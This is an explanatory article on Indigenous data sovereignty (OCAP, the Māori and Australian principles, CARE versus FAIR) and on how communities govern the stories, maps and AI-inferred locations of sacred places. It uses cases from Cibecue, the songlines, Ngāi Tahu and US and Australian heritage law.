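# Indigenous data sovereignty and AI systems that locate cultural places and stories

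## What is place-based storytelling, and what counts as a site marker?

Place-based storytelling keeps history, law, ceremony and practical knowledge in stories that belong to particular places. Many Indigenous peoples teach this way, and many have rules about who may tell a story, who may hear it, and who may show an outsider where it happened. AI systems now make those rules harder to enforce, because a model can infer a location from a photograph, a written description or a satellite image, including one that nobody has published. The main framework for deciding who should have a say is Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of an Indigenous people to govern how its data is collected, stored, used and shared.

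### How a story belongs to a place

*Stalking with Stories* (1984), by the anthropologist Keith Basso, is a classic account of place-based storytelling. Basso describes learning place names in 1977, and stories the year after, from Nick Thompson, an elder and medicine man in Cibecue, a Western Apache settlement of about 1,100 people in east-central Arizona. With a colleague, Basso mapped nearly 104 square kilometres around the settlement and recorded 296 Apache place names. Thompson was not impressed by the maps. "White men need paper maps," he said. "We have maps in our minds." Almost all the recorded names are complete sentences, and about nine in ten describe how the place looks. One translates as "water flows downward on top of a series of flat rocks".

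Place names matter most in what the people of Cibecue call historical tales. These are short stories, usually under five minutes, about someone who broke a social rule and suffered for it. The teller opens and closes with the name of the place where it happened, and aims the tale at a listener who has recently done something similar. In June 1977, a seventeen-year-old came to a girls' puberty ceremony with her hair in pink plastic curlers, though custom called for women to wear their hair loose. Nobody mentioned it. Two weeks later, at a family birthday party, her grandmother told the tale of an Apache policeman who had behaved too much like a white man, and the young woman got up and walked home. "I shot her with an arrow," the grandmother explained. About two years later, Basso drove the young woman past the place in the tale and pointed it out, and she told him that she knew it and that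 "it stalks me every day."

A transcript of the policeman's tale with a map reference would preserve all its words but would record almost nothing of what happened at the party. The tale was powerful because of who told it, who was listening and what the listener had done. The place then kept the lesson in her mind.

In Australia, a story may follow a songline, a path across land or sky that creator-beings travelled. People pass songlines on in song, story, dance and painting. The Seven Sisters songline tells of sisters fleeing a shape-shifting man. In 2017, custodians from the Martu, Ngaanyatjarra and Anangu Pitjantjatjara Yankunytjatjara (APY) lands presented parts of it at the National Museum of Australia, in an exhibition that covered some 7,000 kilometres of country. In the Australian Government's *Following the Seven Sisters*, Inawinytji Williamson, a senior law woman, said they presented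 it so that all people, "white and black", could see and understand, and to teach the custodians' own grandchildren.

McAlpine and Keller (2017), in *Telling the story of Songlines*, recalled that the museum's curators learned the story by driving between its sites, where custodians told each episode in its own place. The sequence was hard to reconstruct from a veranda far away. People who could recite the song also knew where to find the next waterhole. At one site, two different stories overlap. An artist had once told a questioner both, and over the years the documentation of a painting merged them into a single Seven Sisters episode. Martu custodians noticed the error when they were back on country and had the curators remove the painting from the exhibition. Any system trained on the older documentation would have learned the error as fact.

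Māori tradition also joins names to journeys. In *Tapa whenua*, an entry in New Zealand's national encyclopedia, Taonui tells of the Northland ancestor Tōhē, who named more than 100 places on a single walk. Some songs and chants list such names, and Taonui describes them as oral maps of an ancestor's journey or a tribe's boundary. When a name is separated from its story, its form can change too. European explorers misheard Aorere, "floating cloud", and the place became All Day Bay. When New Zealand's mapping agency, LINZ, revised its maps of Māori names in 2023, it could not settle the standard spelling of some names because the stories behind them were not known, according to its *Maps of Te Waipounamu and Te Ika-a-Māui*.

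### Who holds the knowledge

A community seldom has a single owner who can give permission for all of its stories. At Cibecue, anyone may direct a historical tale at a relative, but only medicine men and women perform the myths about how the world began. Those myths are restricted knowledge, meaning knowledge that a community's own rules limit to certain people, times or purposes.

Gender and age are common grounds for restriction. The Anangu, the traditional owners of Uluru in central Australia, live under a body of law called Tjukurpa, which allows only certain people to view or understand some parts of the landscape. Parks Australia's *Photography* (2021), a brochure for park visitors, states that a person whom Tjukurpa forbids to see a site should not see a photograph or video of it either.

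The organisation Local Contexts has turned distinctions like these into labels that communities attach to digital copies of their heritage. Its *TK and BC Labels Information and Activity Packet* (2023) lists labels for clan, family, men only, women only, and secret or sacred material, and one for material that several communities share. Local Contexts' *TK Seasonal* describes another label, for material that people traditionally hear or use only at a particular time of year. Communities in several countries helped develop the labels, so they are probably a fair guide to the divisions that recur across communities.

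*Creating and curating Songlines* (Neale, 2017), by the songlines project's lead curator, describes how such divisions affected the team's work. On long desert trips, the team would reach a site and record nothing because the people entitled to speak for it were not there. To film a single rock art site in the APY lands, the team had to consult nine community councils as well as the traditional owners, since the songline connects that site to others before and after it. Consultation did not remove every disagreement. At one meeting, two groups argued fiercely over which of them had the right to paint the Seven Sisters, and Neale declined to say who was correct. An outsider who had asked only one of those groups would have received sincere consent that the other group disputed.

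Neale also warned against sorting whole stories into men's and women's. In her view, so-called women's business is usually one component of something larger, and the same narrative has different versions for children, adults and people with restricted knowledge. A single story can therefore have both open and restricted parts, and someone who has a complete recording cannot tell from the recording alone where the open part ends.

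### The forms of a site marker

A site marker is anything that tells people a place is significant. Some are physical objects at the site, such as a sign, a plaque or a cairn (a pile of stones built as a landmark or memorial). People who read a plaque have already found the place, and a community that regrets the plaque can remove it.

Other markers are records. A map pin is a symbol on a digital map, usually with a name. A register entry is a line in an official list, such as a list of heritage sites or approved place names. A photo tag is the location that a phone writes into an image file, or that the phone's owner adds when posting the picture. The simplest record is a coordinate, a pair of numbers for latitude and longitude, which anyone can use to recreate the pin. People can read all of these records from another continent and copy them for free, and the copies remain after the original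 is deleted.

Communities sometimes want markers to protect places. The Uluru brochure includes a map of the sensitive areas so that visitors know where not to take photos, but the map also shows every reader which places matter most. This seems hard to avoid, because people can't follow a rule about a place unless they can identify the place.

Most of the Cibecue names describe visible features, so a stranger who reads a translated name has something to look for, even without a map. The name would also help software that compares text with aerial images. Publishing a list of names this exact therefore partly marks the sites.

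### From a speaker to a pin

Ngāi Tahu, the Māori tribe whose territory covers most of New Zealand's South Island, has publicly described how its place names went from being passed on orally to being shown on screen. In *Kā Huru Manu*, Dimond (2018) recounts Muriel Johnstone's memory of childhood walks with her grandfather. The family had no car, so they went on foot, and when they reached a place he taught her its name and the reason for it. She learned the name and story together, at the place itself, from a relative who had chosen to take her there.

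Mapping began in earnest in 2007 under a panel of elders. The elders told staff where each name belonged, and staff printed the names on labels and stuck them to a large topographic map. According to Kā Huru Manu's *Cultural mapping project begins*, staff then moved the names and their references into a geographic information system, which is software that ties records to positions on a map. Families travelled back to the sites to check the work, and the team recorded elders talking there. Johnstone asked her own relatives before handing over the family's material.

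The tribe put its atlas online in November 2017 with more than 1,000 names, each approved by the local tribal councils. According to Christchurch City Libraries' *Kā Huru Manu* (2018), a report of a talk by the mapping team, the tribe had identified over 6,000 names and made about 1,600 public, and the marae (the local communal centres) would decide when the rest could be published. Published totals vary, but by all of them most of the names were still unpublished.

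Canterbury Maps, a regional map service, announced in *Ngā Ingoa & Ngā Ingoa (awa)* that it had added Ngāi Tahu names from the atlas to its public viewer. New Zealanders can also cite the atlas when they propose an official name. Tamati-Elliffe (2025), in *Special New Zealand presentation on Ngāi Tahu's online cultural heritage atlas*, reports that the national naming board regards the atlas as authoritative, while the tribe's governing corporation still owns and hosts it.

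Johnstone's grandfather chose his listener and could save a story for another walk, whereas a map viewer shows everyone all its points at once, in no order. A user can copy a name and its position without opening the history that goes with them or learning that a council had to approve their release.

Ngāi Tahu accepted that change for good reasons. The tribe has used the maps to inspect high-country farm leases and to strengthen its cultural evidence in planning processes. There was also a risk of losing stories. Kelly Davis, one of the elders on the panel, died the night before the first mapping meeting. A story that only one person can tell at the place is well guarded, but it can be lost when that person dies.

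### Three acts, three consents

Indigenous data is information in any form about Indigenous peoples, their lands, resources, knowledge and culture, whoever collected it. *AI Reflections*, from the UBC Indigenous Initiatives team at the University of British Columbia, explicitly includes data that anyone collects from Indigenous territories. A tourist's map pin and a government's aerial survey of these territories therefore both count.

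Indigenous data sovereignty treats authority over such information as a collective right, while campaigns for data rights have more often focused on individual rights. Kukutai (2023), in *Indigenous data sovereignty*, traces the idea to older struggles over land and self-government. Several sets of principles describe what it requires, the best known being the CARE Principles.

Free, prior and informed consent is a community's agreement, given without pressure, before the act and with full information. It includes the power to refuse. For Kukutai, the information owed to a community also covers later uses of its data "by humans and machines", so a consent form that doesn't mention AI is incomplete.

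Consent for place-linked knowledge has to cover three separate acts: recording a story, marking its place, and letting a machine learn from or infer the story or the place. People may reasonably agree to one and refuse another. The songline custodians, for example, recorded much of their material for an archive that their own communities would use, and visitors to the exhibition read only what McAlpine and Keller called a "snippet".

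The Anangu owners of Uluru agreed to let Google show the park on Street View, but their agreement did not cover everything else the platform could show. Google added the park to Street View, its service of linked panoramic photographs, in June 2017. *Experience the songlines of Uluṟu with Google Maps Street View* (Pellegrino, 2017) describes two years of work with the Anangu to capture the park according to Tjukurpa. Sammy Wilson narrated and Reggie Uluru sang, so visitors heard chosen stories at chosen places. Three years later, Gadgets 360 reported that Google had removed user images that let people walk virtually on the rock, after Parks Australia passed on the owners' wishes. The Anangu had long asked visitors not to climb it, and the climb had closed permanently in October 2019.

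Machine learning raises the same difficulty with material already online. The UBC team expects bots gathering training data to scrape whatever is openly accessible, including records that researchers, churches and governments took without consent. Connected Minds' *Data as Relation* (2026), an account of a workshop that Daisy and Julianna Peter-Paul led on Wabanaki teachings, rejects the idea that access amounts to permission. Oregon Digital's *Local Contexts* reproduces the text of the secret/sacred label, which states that material with this label "was never free, public, or available for everyone".

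A developer who wants to train a system on a recording can ask for consent from the person with authority over it. But a system might infer a site's location without using any recording that someone has authority over, for example by combining a stranger's holiday photograph with a descriptive name in an old book. Custodians who had refused every request to record the story or mark the site would never have been asked to consent to this inference.

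## What do the principles of Indigenous data sovereignty ask for?

The main statements of Indigenous data sovereignty define Indigenous data by the people and land it concerns, a definition broad enough to cover a location that an AI system infers but none of its sources states. First Nations in Canada, Māori in New Zealand, and Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples in Australia each wrote a statement before an international group published the CARE Principles in 2019. The later statements borrow from the earlier ones, but each adds something.

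### OCAP and physical possession

The oldest set of principles is OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession). It belongs to First Nations, the largest of Canada's three Indigenous peoples (the others are Inuit and Métis). In *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®*, the First Nations Information Governance Centre traces it to a 1998 meeting of the committee for a national health survey. The Centre credits the first version, "OCA", to Cathryn George, who represented the Association of Iroquois and Allied Indians. The committee soon added possession.

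Ownership means that a community collectively owns its information, just as a person owns personal information. Control covers every stage of research, from planning to managing the results. Access gives a community the right to see information about itself, wherever it is held, and to decide who else may see it. Possession is physical control of the data, which the Centre describes as the way a community asserts and protects its ownership.

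Possession matters because a community can own recordings in principle while a university keeps the only copies. The community then has to ask the university for its own material and trust it to refuse other people's requests. If the community keeps the recordings in its own archive, it can refuse those requests itself. But holding the original survey of a site does little to protect its location once the coordinates have leaked onto a public website.

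First Nations had practical reasons to want all four. The Centre lists studies that damaged trust, including research on the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona. Members of the tribe gave blood for diabetes research in the 1990s, and researchers later used the samples to study other topics. Since 1998, First Nations have passed their own privacy laws, set up committees to review research and signed data-sharing agreements.

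The First Nations Information Governance Centre insists that OCAP is specifically for First Nations and that each community may interpret it differently. It trademarked the name after finding that researchers and others were distorting its meaning. But OCAP has not displaced Canadian law. A discussion paper by the Centre (2022) defines First Nations data sovereignty as the governance of First Nations data by First Nations laws, and supports First Nations who are pressing Canada to change its Privacy Act.

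### What New Zealand and Australia added

Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network formed in October 2015, published its *Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* in 2018. The six principles are rangatiratanga (authority), whakapapa (relationships), whanaungatanga (obligations), kotahitanga (collective benefit), manaakitanga (reciprocity) and kaitiakitanga (guardianship). They apply to "digital or digitisable" knowledge about or from Māori people, language, culture, resources or environments. A Māori elder's story is therefore Māori data even if the elder has never let anyone record it, because someone could record it.

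Whakapapa means genealogy, and the network applies it to data as well as people. Every dataset should come with metadata (information about the data) that shows where it came from, why and in what circumstances it was collected, and who was involved. The merged stories in the songlines painting's documentation were a provenance problem.

The network also wants Māori data stored in New Zealand whenever possible. Te Mana Raraunga says that data is usually subject to the law of the country where it is stored, while under Indigenous data sovereignty it is subject to the law of the nation it came from. Data on a server in Auckland is subject to New Zealand law, but that isn't the same as being under Māori authority. Some communities want to go further. In Hill (2026), *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, the technologist Amber Craig says people at Papawai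 Marae are considering how to bring back data about their land and water and host it on their own land.

Two of the network's other demands apply directly to stories and places. Māori are to decide which data is tapu (translated in the document as "controlled") and which is noa ("open"). Free, prior and informed consent must underpin all collection and use of data, and data with less well-defined consent must have stronger governance. The governance requirement suits old archives, where the consent form may be a single vague line or may never have existed.

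Australia's statement came from a summit in Canberra on 20 June 2018. Maiam nayri Wingara, a collective that Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander academics had formed the year before, convened it with the Australian Indigenous Governance Institute. More than 40 Indigenous delegates attended, along with four representatives of Māori data groups. Maiam nayri Wingara and the Australian Indigenous Governance Institute's *Indigenous Data Sovereignty Communique* (2018) records five rights that the delegates asserted:

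- control of the whole data ecosystem, from creation to infrastructure
- data that keeps its context, and that individuals, communities and First Nations can each obtain at their own level
- data that is relevant and supports self-government
- data structures that answer to Indigenous peoples
- data that protects individual and collective interests

The communiqué also affirms a right not to take part in data processes that conflict with these principles. A community can therefore legitimately refuse to have its sites mapped, without having to provide an alternative map.

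### Why CARE answers FAIR

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019) covers Indigenous peoples everywhere. CARE stands for Collective benefit, Authority to control, Responsibility and Ethics. According to the Alliance, Stephanie Russo Carroll of the University of Arizona and Maui Hudson of the University of Waikato led the November 2018 workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, that drafted the principles.

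The drafters were responding to the FAIR Principles, an open-science standard under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. In *The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship*, Wilkinson, Dumontier and colleagues (2016) wanted research data to remain useful to people other than its original producers. They wrote that FAIR "focuses primarily on the data itself".

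A database of burial places could fully meet the FAIR standard even if its makers had never spoken to the descendants of the people buried there. Each record would have a permanent identifier, a clear description, coordinates in a standard format and stated terms of access. "The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance" objects that FAIR encourages sharing while ignoring differences in power and the history of how people collected the data.

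FAIR does not require anyone to publish their data, though people often assume it does. Carroll, Herczog and colleagues (2021) point out in *Operationalizing the CARE and FAIR Principles for Indigenous data futures* that closed data can also be FAIR, as long as the conditions for access are clear. But FAIR leaves open who sets those conditions. *The TripleA Principle* (2026), a proposal for making stored knowledge easier to apply and check, calls this "governance-neutrality".

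According to *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020), the organisers of the workshop that drafted CARE compared nine existing frameworks, six Indigenous and three mainstream. Participants concluded that these were variously about data, people and purpose. They thought the mainstream frameworks already dealt well enough with data, so they wrote about people and purpose. As a result, CARE has no rules on file formats or identifiers, and its drafters meant people to use it with FAIR.

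The same paper compares CARE with the Open Data Charter, a set of principles for government data. The charter reflects all four parts of FAIR, but collective benefit is the only part of CARE it directly addresses. A government could therefore follow the charter and share the benefits of a heritage map, yet give the community no say in whether the map exists.

Each CARE principle has three sub-principles. In plain words, they make these demands of anyone who holds or uses Indigenous data:

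| Sub-principle | Demand |
|---|---|
| C1. Inclusive development and innovation | Help communities to use and reuse data for their own development |
| C2. Improved governance and citizen engagement | Use data to improve services and to show communities what outsiders are doing on their territories |
| C3. Equitable outcomes | Share the value of the data fairly with the community |
| A1. Recognising rights and interests | Respect collective and individual rights to free, prior and informed consent |
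| A2. Data for governance | Give communities the data they need to govern themselves |
| A3. Governance of data | Follow the protocols that communities develop, and let them lead on stewardship and access |
| R1. Positive relationships | Build respect and trust, as the people concerned define them |
| R2. Expanding capability and capacity | Help build data skills, jobs and infrastructure in the community |
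| R3. Indigenous languages and worldviews | Provide resources for data grounded in the community's language and experience |
| E1. Minimising harm and maximising benefit | Judge harm and benefit from the community's point of view |
| E2. Justice | Address imbalances of power, with the community represented in the process |
| E3. Future use | Plan for later uses and harms, and record provenance, purpose, consent and limits on reuse |

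CARE covers knowledge tied to places. Carroll, Garba and colleagues include oral histories, clan knowledge, cultural sites and stories in their definition of Indigenous data. Under "Authority to control", Indigenous peoples determine how data represents and identifies their lands and "geographical indicators". The text doesn't define "geographical indicators", but it seems natural to read the phrase as meaning place names or map pins.

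### How a collective right differs from privacy and copyright

Privacy law protects information about an identifiable person, usually a living one, and that person can agree to share it. The location of a ceremonial site does not identify anyone, so it is not personal data, even when it is the community's most closely guarded knowledge.

The difference also matters when a member of the community wants to share. A woman can publish her own medical history, but under a collective right she can't release a clan's story just because she knows it. Te Mana Raraunga says that individual rights need balancing against group rights, and that in some contexts, which it doesn't list, the collective right will prevail. This is a burden for someone who wants to tell a family story when relatives object, and the principles leave the group to decide, under its own rules, how heavy that burden should be.

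Copyright is an even worse fit. It generally protects the particular words or sounds of a work for a limited number of years, and the rights to an old field recording may belong to whoever made the tape. A story passed down through many generations may have no author whom a court would recognise, and it may be far older than any copyright term. Copyright also doesn't protect facts, such as the location of a spring or a cave, so someone could publish the place a recording describes without infringing the copyright in the recording.

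Under Indigenous data sovereignty, a people keeps authority over a story and its location, no matter who holds the recording or how old the story is. According to the First Nations Information Governance Centre, OCAP was created largely because no law or concept in Western society recognised a community's rights in its information. By 2021, most countries had laws on personal data rights, but community data rights were, according to Carroll, Herczog and colleagues, "just at the beginning of a similar journey".

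### A recorded story and a public map

In a hypothetical case, a local heritage group has a 1986 recording of an elder, who has since died, telling how a spring got its name. The group wants to put the story on a public web map, with a pin at the spring, the audio and a transcript. The elder signed a form that allowed "educational use", and her grandson likes the idea.

Under CARE's principle of collective benefit, the project must benefit the community, so the group should first ask what the community would gain. More visitors might mean income for local guides, or litter and a trampled spring, and only the community can say whether tourism counts as a benefit. Under C1, the group should also support the community's own use of the recording. It could start by handing over a good copy, which the community might want for its school even if it doesn't want a map.

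Authority to control is the hardest principle for the plan to meet. The elder agreed to educational use before public web maps existed, so her form cannot show informed consent to a pin that anyone can copy. Her grandson may be able to speak for the family, but A1 recognises collective as well as individual rights to consent, so his approval isn't enough. The group can't settle the matter by writing a better form, because A3 gives the community the right to develop the protocol. The community also needs to agree to the pin, because it represents their land, and to the spelling of the name beside it.

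The heritage group may not know who can give that agreement. The story may belong to one clan and the spring to another, or two neighbouring communities may both have ties to the place. The elder may have had the right to tell the story but not to license it. Under CARE, the heritage group needs collective consent, but CARE contains no rule for deciding which council, clan or family can give it. The songlines team faced the same difficulty at a single rock art site. The law of the people concerned has to determine who can consent and, if two groups disagree, how to settle the dispute.

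Responsibility covers how the group should behave if the community says yes. The group should publish evidence of how it is using the recording and what the community is getting from it. It should also help community members learn to run the map themselves, and find money for a transcript in the elder's own language as well as in English. The community should judge whether the group has shown proper respect. For instance, if custom requires silence about the elder for a period after her death, CARE supports following that custom, but the group could not have learned of it from CARE.

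Under Ethics, E1 asks the community, rather than the group's own staff, to judge whether a pin would do harm. The community may know of a burial or a ceremony near the spring that it does not want to explain. E3 requires the group to consider later uses and attach a record to the entry. A useful record would show who told the story, who recorded it and why, who approved the map, and whether anyone may copy the audio or put it into an AI system. CARE sets no penalty for visitors who ignore the record.

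By the end, the heritage group knows that the old form and the grandson's enthusiasm aren't enough for it to publish. It also knows what to discuss with the community and what to write down. It doesn't know whom to approach first, whether the story is restricted, or how close to the spring a pin may go. The community might also agree to the audio but not the pin.

### Local standards come before CARE

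The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, which maintains CARE, has since made explicit that the principles depend on local rules. Its *CARE Directs Us Home* (31 July 2025) is for everyone who uses the principles or Indigenous data. Where a people has its own data standards, the Alliance wants outsiders to put those first. CARE is the minimum for all Indigenous data, and a community without its own standards may use it as a framework for writing some.

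The communiqué lists many of the local documents, including a research policy of the Karuk Tribe in the United States, principles on Sámi ownership of and access to data, and Māori, Australian and First Nations statements. An outsider who works with one of these peoples should begin with that people's document. The alliance's reason is that a local standard makes an institution accountable to the particular people whose data it holds, whereas an institution that has promised only to follow CARE could be accountable to nobody in particular.

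The alliance also applies CARE to data that people have already collected, including the 1986 tape. It recommends starting with CARE before making data FAIR. This order matters for a map because a decision to withhold the spring's location would come too late if the heritage group had already given the spring a permanent identifier, a precise coordinate and a search engine listing.

This still assumes that an institution knows what data it has. In *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty*, Brown, West and colleagues (2026) argue that New Zealand's universities "have no idea what data they have" because they have no internal means of tracking Māori research data. A tribe can't ask for the return of a recording, or object to its use, if neither the tribe nor the university knows that the university has it.

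Brown and colleagues propose findability, governance and engagement, which depend on one another. Findability means that descriptions and metadata let people discover that the data exists, where it came from and which Māori interests it involves. Governance means settling who has authority over the data, at the right scale, which may be an iwi (a tribe) or a hapū (a subgroup of an iwi). Engagement is a lasting relationship between the institution and the community that should shape both the research questions and the handling of the results. The paper presents a conceptual framework and reports no trial of it, so it is still unknown how well the three parts would work together in a real university.

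Findability is compatible with keeping some places private. Brown and colleagues want data to be visible on terms that Māori set, which need not mean open. One way to do this is a finding aid, an open index that shows that a record exists and who controls it but leaves out the sensitive part. An entry might read "recorded story, 1986, contact the tribal council". Even an entry like this can reveal too much if its title names the place, so the community needs a say in the index as well as in the record.

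### Are the principles too general to apply?

CARE contains few instructions for developers or archivists. Terms such as "equitable", "respect" and "positive relationships" are broad enough that an organisation could announce that it follows CARE without changing anything it does. That claim is also harder to check than a claim to follow FAIR. Carroll, Herczog and colleagues noted that a researcher working alone can usually test whether data is FAIR, as a technical exercise, while CARE requires engagement with people. They also acknowledged that no process then existed for assessing whether a project met CARE.

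Progress since then has been slow. The same authors hoped for a maturity model, a set of criteria for rating how far an organisation has put the principles into practice, as early as 2022. In October 2025, a conference session, *The CARE Data Maturity model in practice* (Sedran-Price, Taitingfong and Barrowcliffe, 2025), still described the model as "proposed", although the Global Indigenous Data Alliance was already directing communities to it. In Australia, *Indigenous Governance of Data Held by Organisations* (Sedran-Price, Taitingfong and colleagues, 2026) reports increasing calls from communities, governments, statistical agencies and universities for practical guidance, and explains how to apply the Maiam nayri Wingara principles inside such organisations.

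Defenders of the principles reply that the generality is deliberate, because a global document that specified who must sign a consent form would override the community authority it is meant to protect. The First Nations Information Governance Centre similarly says that OCAP is "not a doctrine or a prescription". Each people is supposed to supply the detail, and some First Nations have already done so through privacy laws and review committees. New Zealand's official statistics agency also uses Ngā Tikanga Paihere, a framework based on Māori concepts, to guide the use of Māori data in its large research database.

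This reply is strong where a community has working institutions, and weaker where it has none or where an organisation would prefer not to find them. The framework in *The TripleA Principle* can represent the conditions that CARE requires and make it possible to check whether a user has met them, but it "cannot supply the governance" that decides what they are. If nobody with authority has set any conditions, even a well-designed database will have none to record.

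Still, some parts of CARE are specific enough that an outsider can quickly check whether a project meets them. A project that never asked for collective consent hasn't met A1, and a map entry with no record of provenance or consent hasn't met E3. The objection is much more persuasive against R1, because only the community can say whether a relationship is good. A sensible organisation would publish what it has done on the points that anyone can check and ask the community to assess the rest.

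### Does "Indigenous knowledge" erase the differences?

Karaitiana Taiuru, an independent expert on Indigenous data sovereignty in New Zealand, has a different objection to general frameworks, which is that putting complex, distinct systems into a generic category of "Indigenous knowledge systems" strips them of meaning. In July 2026, Mongabay reported that Taiuru made this criticism of a study in the journal *AI and Ethics* that drew on the Navajo idea of Hózhó (balance and harmony) and the Māori idea of kaitiakitanga to suggest how AI development should change. Taiuru also called it a form of digital colonialism when non-Indigenous engineers and developers write Indigenous values into academic frameworks.

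Taiuru was not talking about CARE, but the criticism could apply to it because CARE uses the word "Indigenous" on almost every line. The part about authorship mostly doesn't apply, because CARE came from an Indigenous-led workshop and drew on statements by particular peoples. *CARE Statement for Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (Leonard, Russo and colleagues, 2023) also reserves sovereignty over the data for Indigenous peoples. Other institutions can support that sovereignty through the way they govern data, but they can't exercise it.

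The loss of meaning is a more serious worry. A framework that explains kaitiakitanga and Hózhó as versions of a single idea has to leave out whatever they don't share. CARE can partly avoid this because it concerns who decides, not what Indigenous peoples believe. The rule "ask the people whose place this is" can apply to both the Navajo Nation and a Māori tribe without implying that they would give the same answer. The 2025 communiqué strengthens this defence by putting each people's own standards first.

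Even so, some loss of meaning seems unavoidable. Te Mana Raraunga's own English text translates tapu as "controlled" access, but tapu also has a sense of the sacred that a list of user permissions can't express. Software makes this worse. If the heritage group's database had a single box marked "Indigenous content", a curator could tick it for the elder's story and for a thousand other recordings. The tick would not show whether the story was for women only, for winter only or for everyone, and a later user might treat them all alike.

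Taiuru's argument also applies within a people. "Māori" is a broad category, and authority over a particular spring may rest with a hapū. Ngāti Tiipa, a hapū, has worked on its own data sovereignty since 2018. Clark, Kukutai and colleagues (2025), who include Ngāti Tiipa researchers, wrote practical advice for families, marae and hapū starting the same work. Despite these criticisms, Taiuru regards Indigenous participation as essential if communities are to have real control over how others design and deploy AI.

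## Why are some locations withheld, and how are others published on a community's terms?

Communities withhold locations partly because people have looted and vandalized places they could find. In October 2012, thieves with power saws cut at least four carved panels out of a rock art site in eastern California where Paiute people still held ceremonies. The US Bureau of Land Management, which manages the site, recovered the panels a few months later. In 2022, vandals got into a closed cave in South Australia and scratched graffiti over markings that are more than 20,000 years old and sacred to the Mirning people.

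Investigators rarely find out how a thief or vandal learned of a place, so cases like these can't show how much damage publishing a location causes. The South Australian cave was damaged even though it had a fence and had been on the national heritage list since 2014.

Visitors can also do harm without taking or breaking anything. At Devils Tower, a rock formation in Wyoming, the National Park Service has asked climbers since 1995 to stay off in June, when Lakota and other Plains peoples hold ceremonies there. The closure is voluntary, and some still climb. In Australia's Kakadu National Park, the federal parks agency built a walking track in 2019 without the certificate that Northern Territory law requires. The track was close to a feature that Jawoyn custodians restrict. The High Court of Australia ruled in 2024 that the territory's law applied to the agency.

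Under some peoples' law, taking knowledge is harmful even if nobody visits the place, so a count of looted sites would miss this harm. *The CARE Principles and the Reuse, Sharing, and Curation of Indigenous Data* (Gupta, Martindale and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Tsimshian of the Pacific Northwest coast. Tsimshian stories, or adawx, belong to family groups that trace descent through mothers. An adawx connects its holders to Spirit Beings and is itself a spiritual person, so taking one without permission is a form of abduction.

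### Two American laws with opposite starting points

US law guards against some of these harms, but it gives the decision to officials. Section 304 of the National Historic Preservation Act requires them to withhold a historic place's location, character or ownership if they find that disclosure might seriously invade privacy, put the place at risk or interfere with traditional religious use. The Advisory Council on Historic Preservation (ACHP) is the federal agency that writes the rules for reviews under the act. ACHP's *Frequently Asked Questions on Protecting Sensitive Information About Historic Properties* (2016) describes the procedure:

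1. A member of the public requests a record, or an official notices that it is sensitive.
2. The official can ask the people who value the place what disclosure would do, and then drafts a version without the sensitive parts.
3. The official consults the Keeper of the National Register of Historic Places, who works within the National Park Service. Unless both agree that the information meets the test, section 304 doesn't protect it.
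4. If they do agree, the Keeper decides who may still see the full version.

The test requires only a reasonable possibility of harm, and the ACHP advises officials to defer broadly to practitioners' account of how they use a place. Location information includes photographs and drawings that show where a place is in relation to landmarks, so an official can withhold a picture that has no coordinates if someone could find the place from it.

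But a tribe can't make the decision alone. Even a Tribal Historic Preservation Officer, who can act as the official in this procedure, needs the Keeper's agreement. The process also begins with a presumption of disclosure, because the Freedom of Information Act gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. And section 304 does not bind private contractors, so an agency that tells a survey firm where a shrine is needs a confidentiality clause in the contract to keep the firm from publishing the location.

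Under Section 9 of the Archaeological Resources Protection Act, as it appears in the U.S. Code (2017), an agency may not release the nature or location of a protected archaeological resource unless the federal land manager finds that disclosure would serve the law's purposes and create no risk of harm. This rule applies even if the place does not qualify for the National Register. A state governor can obtain the information by naming the site or area, giving a purpose and promising confidentiality. Section 9 has no matching provision for tribes.

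Section 9 is also limited to material remains that are at least 100 years old and on public or tribal land. A spring where an ancestor stopped to drink may have no remains. In that case, of the two sections, only section 304 could cover it, and only if the spring qualifies for the National Register.

Officials use section 304 most often during Section 106 reviews, in which federal agencies consider how a project would affect historic places. The ACHP voted 16–5 on 24 July 2026 to advance a rewrite of the rules for these reviews, according to Turtle Talk's *ACHP Moving to Dramatically Weaken Section 106 Tribal Consultation* (2026). In mid-August the draft was still under White House review. Bartoo-Smith (2026) reported in *National Congress of American Indians urges tribes to advocate against proposed changes* that the draft would make tribal consultation optional for development on ancestral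 lands. NATHPO (2026), the national association of tribal preservation officers, warns in a guide that it would also change which places agencies consider and how they treat tribal knowledge.

The ACHP can't repeal section 304, because Congress enacted it. But an agency that consults tribes less often is less likely to hear that a place is sensitive before publishing a report about it.

### A register and a silent file

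The certificate that the parks agency lacked at Kakadu comes from the Aboriginal Areas Protection Authority, which keeps the Northern Territory's register of sacred sites under a 1989 act. Aboriginal land councils nominate most of the authority's board, with equal numbers of men and women. The act protects every sacred site in the territory, registered or not.

A company that plans to dig or build can apply to the authority for a certificate. Staff consult the custodians, and the certificate then sets out where the company may work and on what conditions. The company can learn to keep its machines out of an area without learning what happened there. However, the act gives a defence to someone who had no reasonable grounds to suspect that a site was sacred. A site that custodians tell nobody about is still legally protected, but a prosecution for damaging it may be harder to win.

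New Zealand's "silent files" reveal even less. In Canterbury, Ngāi Tahu's local councils, or rūnanga, have had areas drawn on planning maps without describing what is inside. When someone applies to build in one of these areas, planners know to involve the rūnanga. Its members can then say whether the plan would do harm and suggest moving a trench without explaining why. The Resource Management Act 1991 supported this approach by letting local authorities restrict evidence at a hearing to avoid disclosing the location of a wāhi tapu, or sacred place.

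A silent file still reveals that there is something to find. If the area is large, a treasure hunter gains little, but many farmers and builders have to consult the rūnanga about work that turns out to be harmless. If the area is small, the file almost gives away the exact location. The rūnanga also needs people with time to answer requests, because a silent file protects very little if nobody can respond. Gupta and colleagues report that First Nations in British Columbia already receive more requests to review developments than they have staff to handle.

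### Does a place have to be disclosed to be protected?

All these systems work best when someone shares information with an official, which is risky for a tribe that wants protection under section 304. The tribe has to reveal enough about a place for officials to assess whether it qualifies for the National Register. If they decide it doesn't, they can't use section 304 to withhold what the tribe has told them. The ACHP warns people about this risk before they share anything.

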